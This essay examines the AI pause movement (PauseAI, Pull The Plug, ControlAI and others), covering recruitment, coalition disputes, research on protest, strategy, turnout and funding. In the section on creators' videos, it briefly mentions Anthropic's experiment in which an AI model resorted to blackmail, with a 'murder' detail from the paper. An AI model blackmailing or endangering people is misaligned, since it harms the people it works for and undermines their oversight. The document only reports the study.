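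Many members of PauseAI cannot realistically contribute through technical work or large donations. A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia says he has no technical skills or capital, so talking to politicians is probably the most useful thing he can do. A software developer who now volunteers full-time says much the same, adding that he was unlikely to earn enough to make large donations, especially now that AI is replacing people in his profession.

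People with scientific training give up more. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch. Rehman has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. The degree would be no use to her if she is right, but if superintelligence is fifteen years away, she might have helped the movement more by finishing, because it will need people with scientific training for a long time. Anyone unsure of the timing has a good reason to choose reversible commitments, such as suspending a degree, which can usually be resumed.

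### The routes people describe

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI activists why they joined. The evidence comes from interviews and activists' own writing, and it is probably skewed, because journalists prefer striking stories and people who left after a few meetings are rarely interviewed.

Several of the best-known activists already worked in or close to AI. Trazzi studied in Paris and spent three years on AI safety and alignment research before making films and interviews about the danger. According to Futurism, he told reporters at the March 2026 protest that AI able to automate AI research could cause human extinction, and that the heads of the laboratories also say the risk is real. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years. In 2023 he spent about six months working out where he could have the most impact, and then worked unpaid for PauseAI for two years.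 Meindertsma worked in a related field as a software entrepreneur.

*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter first thought about dangerous AI at college, and that ChatGPT made his fear concrete. By then he was an experienced activist in other protest movements. In April 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's office, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. He moved to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI.

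The maths teacher had no such background. He became convinced mostly by reading online and talking privately to people, and began contacting politicians in early 2025. His gut feeling from the start was that a treaty had about a 15% chance. He thinks he is changing some politicians' minds, though "way too gradually", and admits that fifty people close to politicians would do far better than a teacher with no connections. As far as he can tell, nobody in Australia with those connections is trying to persuade politicians.

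Emma had never taken direct action before she joined Pull The Plug. She signed up after growing more alarmed over the summer, first by the attack on Hugging Face and then by Coxon's resignation. When her group planned its protest, the others present included a former climate protester and a campaigner who knew the anti-nuclear movement.

### What research on protest suggests

In a 2008 meta-analysis, the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 results from studies of protest. They found that people were more likely to take part if they felt a sense of injustice, believed their group could succeed, and identified with the group. Each factor had a medium-sized effect (a correlation of roughly 0.35) and still predicted participation after the researchers allowed for the other two. Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than judging that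 something was unfair, and identifying with a movement predicted it better than belonging to a social group.

The belief in success that researchers studied is mainly a belief about the group. Olson's self-interested person asks "Will my presence change the result?", whereas protesters seem to ask "Can we win?" The protesters' question is fairly sensible if many people are deciding at the same time and will mostly decide the same way, though an economist might call it a mistake.

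The finding on anger may explain why so many activists talk about consent. People might get angry at a company that risks their lives, even though a probability of 10% does not make most of them angry. Emma's fellow protesters shouted "We did not consent" as people at the dinner wrestled them out of the door.

A shared identity is harder for this movement to build. Much of the research on protest concerns people who share a disadvantage, such as women or members of an ethnic minority. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people building AI, so new members don't already belong to a wronged group and the movement has to create a group for them. The software developer had learned about AGI from podcasts and joined PauseAI's online community in early 2026. He first met people who shared his fear at a PauseAI conference in Brussels that February, and he had quit his job by March.

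His story fits what the sociologist Doug McAdam found in a 1986 study of applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly by knowing other participants and having more experience of activism. If the same is true of AI, having a friend who campaigns may be a better predictor of whether someone joins a campaign than their p(doom).

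Fear alone can put people off. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed research on frightening health messages and found that the messages worked best when they also offered an effective way to respond. Strong fear without a believable remedy tended to make people deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. Emma describes something similar when she says it is easy "to fall into a spiral that it's too late". The comparison with health is imperfect, because quitting smoking considerably lowers a person's own risk and joining a march does not. But it suggests a difficulty for campaigners who, like Soares, think catastrophe is almost certain. Their listeners may avoid thinking about the danger unless they also believe that governments can stop it.

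### Coxon's resignation and the rush to join

Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*) and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Shor found that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week that month as in the whole previous year.

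Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI had already doubled over the summer, to about 100 a week, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Guardian's report. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 people signed up. In 2025, about two years after it was founded, PauseAI had reported just over 600 members in all. (srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article based on the Guardian's, makes 681 sound like PauseAI's total number of volunteers rather than one week's sign-ups.)

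PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest. People who had just read a terrifying story could therefore act on it almost at once, and researchers who study fear recommend combining fear with a way to act. But the news alone might have caused the same rush, and the figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

A sign-up is also a much smaller commitment than Reichstadter's or the software developer's. PauseAI has not said how many of the 681 came to a meeting, and its leaders had admitted months earlier that newcomers were arriving faster than the organisation could take them in. But Fournes told the Guardian that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give the cause far more of their time.

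Miller noticed the change when he handed out leaflets at Brixton tube station in London. He called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done", because someone came up to talk every few minutes. Young people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone, but others wanted to talk about sloppy work at the office and schoolchildren losing the ability to think.

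## Extinction and present harms in one movement

The people who stopped to talk to Miller in Brixton had different reasons for worrying about AI, and so do the people who march. The founding director of PauseAI Australia guesses that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about something else. Campaigners disagree about whether to welcome these people whatever their reasons or to keep the message on extinction.

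### The London march

PauseAI held its march of 28 February 2026 with Pull The Plug, a group that works mainly on present harms. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull The Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to a report reproduced by Formosa Deportiva, Pull The Plug's organisers told the Guardian that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group.

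Pull The Plug disrupts industry events, but its main demand is for citizens' assemblies on AI. Organisers pick members of the public at random, so that the assembly resembles the population, and ask them to recommend policies after hearing from experts. Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls on the British government to fund assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. It describes the group as "not against tech", and says the group will set up an assembly itself if the government prefers to listen to lobbyists.

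The idea has some academic support. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly with a real role in decisions. Pull The Plug goes further and wants the assembly's decisions to be binding. Transformer notes that movements on climate and the economy have often asked for assemblies but rarely made much progress.

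Pull The Plug's demand follows closely from the argument about consent, because it would let the public decide which risks to take. But it would not guarantee a halt, since an assembly could hear all the evidence and vote to carry on, and a British assembly could not bind a company in San Francisco.

The organisers of the February march asked for different things. PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle", which would take effect if everyone else paused too and independent auditors verified it. Pull The Plug's *March Against The Machines* asked the government for citizens' assemblies. Mad Youth Organise, a third group, wanted a tax on big tech, as Real Media reported. Fournes told the crowd, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." That overstated their agreement, since a tax would not necessarily slow AI development and an assembly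 might prefer to speed it up.

The marchers' concerns were just as varied. Transformer's reporter often heard about data centres and their water use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a landmark legal case against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, said his main concern was being turned into one of Bostrom's paperclips.

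PauseAI's British branch says the two main groups turned out in equal numbers, and *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in coalition building. A volunteer in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed that "thousands" marched, but no other account supports this figure.

The blogger sayyesdono objected to the mixture in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, complaining that "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" made AI sound transformative and so worked as hype for it. The blogger thought this rhetoric was the worst possible basis for a popular front. Talk of extinction can evidently put off some of the people a coalition is meant to attract.

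### One demand, many reasons

Holly Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". Its members include artists, climate activists, actors who want to control digital copies of themselves, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore mainly fears extinction, but she also worries about the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. She thinks nobody has to choose between these concerns, because stopping companies from building more powerful models would help with all of them. She calls the feud between people who work on AI ethics and those who work on extinction risk "silly".

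A halt would help most with harms that grow as models become more capable. It would do less about harms from existing models, most of which PauseAI would leave legal. For most of these concerns there is also a remedy that would be easier to win:

| Concern | What a halt to frontier training would do | What might satisfy people sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Stop new models from taking over more work, but leave companies free to use current ones | Union agreements or income support |
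| Copying of creative work | Stop some new copying, but leave existing models on sale | Licences and payment |
| Surveillance | Very little, because it doesn't need frontier AI | Limits on what police and employers may do |
| Data centres | Probably reduce demand for new ones | A local refusal of planning permission |
| Undemocratic control | Allow time for a public decision | A binding citizens' assembly |

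Elmore is right that the concerns don't conflict, and an illustrator loses nothing by supporting a halt. But if AI companies agreed to pay illustrators for their work, many illustrators might stop protesting, and the companies could keep working towards superintelligence.

### Keeping extinction first

One former organiser spent about a year at PauseAI and came to reject the broad approach. The organiser had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to eventually come to care about the risk of extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But these people were harder to recruit than expected. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

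The organiser now thinks every action should put extinction "front-and-centre", even when the action is about something else. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, the placards, speeches and comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care.

Finding allies seems to have become easier since then, judging by the equal turnout in February. But Pull The Plug's supporters came through their own group, with their own demand, so their presence does not show that they had changed their minds. Nobody seems to have measured how often people do. Someone alarmed by catastrophic risks can also join Pull The Plug rather than PauseAI, as Emma, the bartender, did.

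PauseAI's British branch takes a middle position. It focuses on human-level and superhuman AI rather than current harms, but it also talks about job automation and autonomous killer robots, which it considers important in themselves and "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. This resembles the theory about vegans, but the choice of issues makes it more plausible. Automation and autonomous weapons are likely to get worse as AI improves, so someone who fears them has a continuing reason to want a halt, whereas an artist who wants payment may not. The branch also regards the name PauseAI as a safeguard, because a demand in the group's name is hard to water down.

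In Australia, PauseAI accepts members with other grievances but tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If somebody raises data centres, its volunteers are supposed to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. An alignment researcher welcomed this and said it was quite different from what PauseAI did in Britain.

There is little direct evidence about which message makes people want a halt. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. That fits the British choice of stepping stones, but someone who sees AI as a threat may want only a ban on autonomous weapons.

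### The October walkout

The "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026 involved a much broader coalition. Irreplaceable, the group behind it, listed 18 partners, including Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, and the nurses' union and climate groups mentioned earlier. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US was on the list. The organisers combined the different causes in one sentence: "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

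Protests took place in more than 50 US cities, according to a France 24 report summarised in UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. News reports describe several of the events but give no national attendance figure, so the walkout's size is hard to compare with that of earlier protests.

The reasons people gave varied by place. Students at Florida A&M University were mainly concerned about surveillance, and one complained that AI was rejecting job applicants before a recruiter saw them, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines talked about the climate, classmates who used AI for their homework, and computer engineers who were graduating into a job market where they were no longer in demand. Before the Boston walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze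 on AI development* (2026) listed seven universities whose students planned to take part. Demonstrators went to the Massachusetts State House, and the president of the state teachers' association asked for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

None of the people quoted in these local reports mentioned extinction, although Irreplaceable had filled its page with warnings about it from AI researchers. This may partly reflect whom reporters chose to quote, since local stations look for local concerns. Even so, the warnings from inside the industry seem to have given the walkout its urgency, while many people joined because of other grievances.

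The walkout also shows how a demand can change when it spreads. WTXL reported that the organisers wanted a freeze until the public had more say over AI, a share of its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. PauseAI wants guaranteed safety before training of powerful AI resumes, and "stronger" protections could fall far short of that. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the organiser in downtown Denver demanded a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres. Colorado can restrict data centres within its borders, but companies could build them elsewhere and train the same models. People who favour a single message worry about this outcome, in which residents near the proposed sites win something real but the risk of extinction barely changes.

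### Separate marches

By the end of the year, the two main organisers of February's march were planning separate marches. PauseAI's British branch held its own in London on 21 November. The marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak talked about extinction and loss of control. One of them, 24-year-old Josh, feared "a risk to all humans on the planet".

Pull The Plug planned its march for two weeks later, on 5 December, starting at the BBC. Its reasons for marching, given in *Let People Control AI*, include misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, but not extinction or superintelligence. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group planned to follow the march with a discussion of the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on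 AI.

Pull The Plug welcomed anyone concerned about AI, so PauseAI's members could join. The two marches do not prove that the groups had quarrelled, but a person could have attended either march without hearing much about the other's main concern.

### The charge of distraction

Some people who work on present harms would prefer campaigners not to talk about extinction at all. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards extinction talk as a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

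Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt this complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the debate, while arguing that companies should regulate themselves;
- AI companies get to frame public discussion around future risks;
- politicians write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues question whether the premises are true.

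They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it would have attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. More investment also need not distract from current problems, since some of it could go towards fixing them. Many executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and others with no AI company to protect.

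The reply about investment is convincing. The reply about executives is weaker, because a long list of signatories does not show who has influence with ministers. In any case, the distraction argument is about where people should direct their attention, so it cannot show that the risk is small.

Researchers can test whether people do get distracted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not fit the hypotheses to the results.

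The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated possible effects of AI by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

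The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the existential headlines than among people who read none. A star marks a result that is still statistically significant after allowing for the large number of hypotheses, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi gave no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
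| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, though all three should be if extinction talk distracted people. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures suggest that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

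This is good evidence against the idea that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about deepfakes or bias. But five headlines are a weak treatment that raised belief in existential harm by only about a quarter of a point, and years of news coverage might affect both kinds of concern more. The experiments also took place two years before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation made extinction a bigger story.

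Institutions need separate consideration, because a minister may worry about two problems but have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

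Evidence from Britain on whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms is ambiguous. In PauseAI (2026), an account of the February march, a campaigner complains that the government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced "no new legislation, not even a consultation". So bills about superintelligence had not displaced work on present harms in Parliament. A critic could answer that ministers used grand talk about the future to avoid acting on those harms.

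The two causes may also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms would also reduce existential risk, although the paper does not estimate by how much. Some laws would serve both causes directly. PauseAI's British branch favours stronger liability for developers whose systems cause harm, and has begun a campaign for an AI Liability Bill. Such a law could help someone an AI system has injured, and would give companies a reason to be more careful with later systems.

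## How campaigners expect to win

An AI Liability Bill or a treaty can pass only if politicians are willing to fight for it, and most of the movement's lawful work aims to give them a reason to do so.

### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

In PauseAI's theory of change, its account of how it will bring about a pause, da Rui and Fournes begin by imagining an expert from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The MEP believes most of what she hears, but acting on it would use up political capital and antagonize an industry her government is courting. Her constituents never write to her about AI, so she goes back to the subjects they do write about. Da Rui and Fournes then imagine the same briefing after voters have been contacting her about AI for six months and seem likely to remember it at the next election. In that case, it is politically feasible for her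 to act.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, adds that people who agree keep quiet partly because it is riskier to be wrong alone than with others. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls usually keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone gets the blame. Politicians face a similar risk, and a visible movement reduces it because they would no longer be alone if they turned out to be wrong.

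Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs five things:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive;
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use;
5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

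PauseAI says it works mainly on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the other two mostly to scientists and policy organisations. It expects a shock to create the opening for a treaty. The writers Mark and Paul Engler call the surge of mass participation that can follow such an event a "moment of the whirlwind". Da Rui and Fournes think a surge achieves little unless the movement already has trained organisers and a clear demand.

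PauseAI's claim to meet the third condition is doubtful. The United States and China matter most, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is not part of it. One reader gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American rather than Australian policymakers. An Australian replied that a coalition of less powerful countries could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. That might help the superpowers agree on terms once both wanted a deal, but it would not persuade them to seek one.

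China is a particular problem for a theory that relies on voters, since its leaders do not face competitive elections. Da Rui and Fournes point to Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophic risk and a 2024 Communist Party document that called for AI safety oversight. These are signs that influential people are concerned, which is the second condition. PauseAI mostly leaves meeting that condition to others.

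### Four roles in a movement

Da Rui and Fournes explain how the groups fit together using a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American social movement strategist. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

| Moyer's role | What people in it do | Who fills it, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal | The public, helped by science communicators and experts such as Hinton and Bengio |
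| Change Agent | Organise citizens and win over the majority | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Work inside institutions, brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

PauseAI says it protests to show politicians how many voters care and how serious they are, though it knows that people who see it marching will probably take it for a Rebel.

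Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law. It gives the groups a good reason not to fight over roles. It is less useful to a donor, because it treats every role as essential and so cannot show which one most needs the next $10,000.

### What a politician can count

PauseAI takes its idea of an effective constituency from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marchers show worthiness by behaving well, unity by sharing a slogan, and commitment by making sacrifices, such as giving up a Saturday to march in the rain. Numbers are the easiest of the four to report.

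Da Rui and Fournes argue that mass letter-writing can help even if the letters are too clumsy to persuade anybody, because experts make the argument and the letters show that many voters care and want the same thing. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person can show that the campaign deserves to be taken seriously.

PauseAI's online tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Its campaign around the 2026 AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Making emails easier to send increases their number but makes each one weaker evidence of commitment, since a politician has little reason to think that someone who spent a minute on AI will base their vote on it. In Tasmania, a single letter from one volunteer led to the offer of a meeting.

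It is harder to show that campaigners with different worries unite behind one demand. Da Rui and Fournes report that at the assembly after the London march of February 2026, people who had come because of present harms came to demand a pause "of their own accord". An alignment researcher who attended says that people did not agree on anything. By the researcher's account, they sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and at the end somebody read out a longer list. The researcher also complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction during the march, although Transformer reported that the group's leaders did talk about existential risk.

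### Briefings, videos and letters

ControlAI briefs lawmakers directly. A briefer can answer a politician's objections, which a protester at a march cannot, and a small staff can do the work. PauseAI also does some briefing. Its German group has spoken to more than 40 members of the Bundestag and works closely with ControlAI there.

PauseAI US trains voters to contact lawmakers themselves. It has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. If all the calls and emails had gone to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received about nine, which is probably too few for most members to notice.

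ControlAI also pays popular creators to make videos about the danger. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets much of its information this way.

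View counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. Hank Green, who made the sponsored episode, said he still leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Creators learn that frightening details attract viewers. Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views, but titles like that could make the movement appear less worthy, in Tilly's sense.

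Da Rui and Fournes doubt that broadcasting alone creates activists. They cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who found that people take up demanding or controversial behaviour after repeated contact with several people they trust. A recorded talk persuaded the software developer who quit his job to join PauseAI, but only meeting other members convinced him that he could make a difference.

Open letters help most with the second condition, agreement among influential people. Politicians who fear looking foolish can point to the signatures. Employees of AI companies who sign can add that they know the technology from their own work. PauseAI's German group got 152 professors to sign a statement asking the government to support "red lines" for AI.

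PauseAI's own statement on superintelligence won much less support than the Future of Life Institute's. Fournes attributes this to money and contacts. A reader from the French AI safety centre CeSIA suspected that people who want a slowdown might not want to be associated with PauseAI, and wondered whether groups do better if they leave their ultimate demand out of their names. PauseAI's British branch, by contrast, sees its name as a safeguard.

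### Marches timed to summits

PauseAI counts its protest in Brussels on 23 May 2023, which drew five people (Volpicelli, 2023), as its first. It may not have been, because an early list of PauseAI's protests includes others a few days before, at Google DeepMind in London and at OpenAI in San Francisco. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) asked governments to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause development until they were prepared.

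The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and PauseAI protested outside. Summits suit a small movement because ministers and reporters are already paying attention to AI, and groups in different countries can act on the same day. PauseAI organised protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

Other protests have targeted companies. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes one at Google DeepMind in 2025, where protesters accused the company of releasing a model without keeping its promises on risk assessment. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covers a protest on the last day of a technology conference. Africanews' short news report *US* describes protesters outside Anthropic's offices after the company sold shares to the public. On some of their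 signs, they called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a "Really stupid idea".

On 14 November 2026, Stop The AI Race held simultaneous rallies in about twenty cities. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following Thursday, and the protesters wanted them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to an AFP report in La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced that the Paris marchers would walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and then to the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

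| Date | Place | Main demand | Attendance, and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | A summit on AI risks and a pause | 5 (Volpicelli) |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | A pause | No count |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | A pause | No count |
| February 2025 | Several countries | A pause | No count, but larger than in 2024, according to PauseAI |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | That the company keep its safety commitments | About 60 (*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*) |
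| 28 February 2026 | London | Company heads to support a pause; citizens' assemblies; a tax on big tech | More than 300 (PauseAI) |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Companies to promise a pause if all others pause | Nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | An end to the AI race | No count |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 50 American cities | A freeze on AI | No national count |
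| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 (AFP) |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | The same treaty | About 100 (PauseAI's French group, Pause IA) |
| 21 November 2026 | London | A pause and international regulation | "Hundreds" (Yeni Şafak) |
| November 2026 | San Francisco, Anthropic | Human control and strict regulation | No count |
| 5 December 2026 (planned) | London | Democratic control and regulation of AI | Not yet held when Pull The Plug announced it |

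Organisers have a reason to give high estimates of turnout, and two groups can give different figures for the same crowd. Pull The Plug put attendance at the February march at 500.

If PauseAI's British protests had kept doubling in size every seven months, roughly 700 people would have marched in London on 21 November, but the turnout figure of "hundreds" is too vague to test this. In San Francisco, the crowd shrank from nearly 200 in March to about 150 in November, even though the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation came in between. Stop The AI Race was holding rallies in many more cities by then, so its total turnout may have grown.

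Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, said in an AFP report carried by Enikos that people might hear the movement as a whisper. But if everyone kept whispering together, she said, they would make a lot of noise.

### The money

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, plans to spend $100,000 a month on media projects about AI safety, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Six months of that spending would about equal what PauseAI spent in its first three years. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) also lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to Elmore's organisation, so the two PauseAI groups, which have fallen out, share a donor. ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's, according to Fournes.

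PauseAI's leaders say they need $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million they would hire a policy director and two more regional organisers, and develop groups in Asia. With $3.5 million they could run paid advertising and place senior staff in important capitals. They also want a fundraising director so that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing".

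In mid-2026, PauseAI expected its money to run out in October. Fournes then said that a large donation should add two months, which would have carried it to about December, and that PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if no more money arrived. PauseAI UK, which raises its own money, had only about three months' funds when it appealed to donors that summer, but it still organised the November march. The French group, which also funds itself, marched a week earlier.

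PauseAI survived October as a movement. The marches do not show whether its international team can still pay salaries. PauseAI's Australian group says it would miss that team's support but would carry on without it.

### Whether voters have any leverage

The reader from CeSIA, who supports funding PauseAI, doubted that voters have much influence on this decision and thought somebody with contacts in the White House might have far more. As an example, the reader said the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, although no visible group of voters had asked for a ban.

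Fournes answered that politicians may sometimes act without public pressure. But he argued that top leaders are hard to influence, and that the industry already spends heavily on influencing them. A president can also quickly undo anything a predecessor did without a base of public support. This is a good argument that a lasting halt needs public support, though it also implies that the quickest way to get a halt may not involve the public.

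Governments also agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a strong popular movement. Da Rui and Fournes say that AI is different because companies and states have much stronger incentives to keep developing it. That is probably true, but it shows only that a halt to AI will be harder to win, and voters may still be too weak to win it.

*Go Mobilize* compares the early AI protests with those against genetically modified crops and concludes that a lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. Campaigners have since found some allies. Eight of the 720 MEPs came to PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026.

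### Whether there is time

Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. They rely on organisers who train other organisers, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement, so that growth doesn't depend on how many people the central office can hire. While fundraising, Fournes said he was more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

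In 2026 Joseph Miller said the British branch had only about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He saw about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world if the staff stayed the same size, and a 50% chance if it grew to ten.

PauseAI answers that growth need not be steady, because a shock could bring in huge numbers at once. The autumn of 2026 was an early test. Sign-ups jumped after Coxon's resignation, but two months later the marches still drew hundreds of people rather than thousands. PauseAI could say that it lacked the staff to turn sign-ups into marchers, which is why it wants money before the next shock. A sceptic could reply that most people who sign up after a frightening week don't intend to do anything more. If PauseAI gets the money and the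 march after the next shock is still small, the sceptic's explanation will be more plausible.

### Capture by better organised interests

A supporter of a halt relayed another objection from a private chat where most members were hostile to the idea. A mass movement creates a lot of political will, but most of its members cannot follow the details of a law. AI companies have lawyers who can, so they could turn the rules to their own advantage, as American railway companies may once have done.

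One reader replied that even rules captured by the companies might slow the race, which would be better than no rules. That depends on the rules, and the supporter who had raised the objection pointed out that captured rules might instead make the leading companies more powerful or leave China as the only leader in the race.

Another reader noted that the same thing can happen to any regulation, whoever asked for it, so the objection counts equally against ControlAI's quiet briefings. The objection may be slightly weaker there, because a few negotiators who know the subject are harder to fool than a crowd, though they are also easier to ignore.

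Da Rui takes the danger seriously and thinks good design can prevent it. PauseAI has one simple demand, so members can tell when somebody has changed it. Its national groups must accept a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI also hopes members will watch for tricks. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham consortium, and gave examples from greenwashing.

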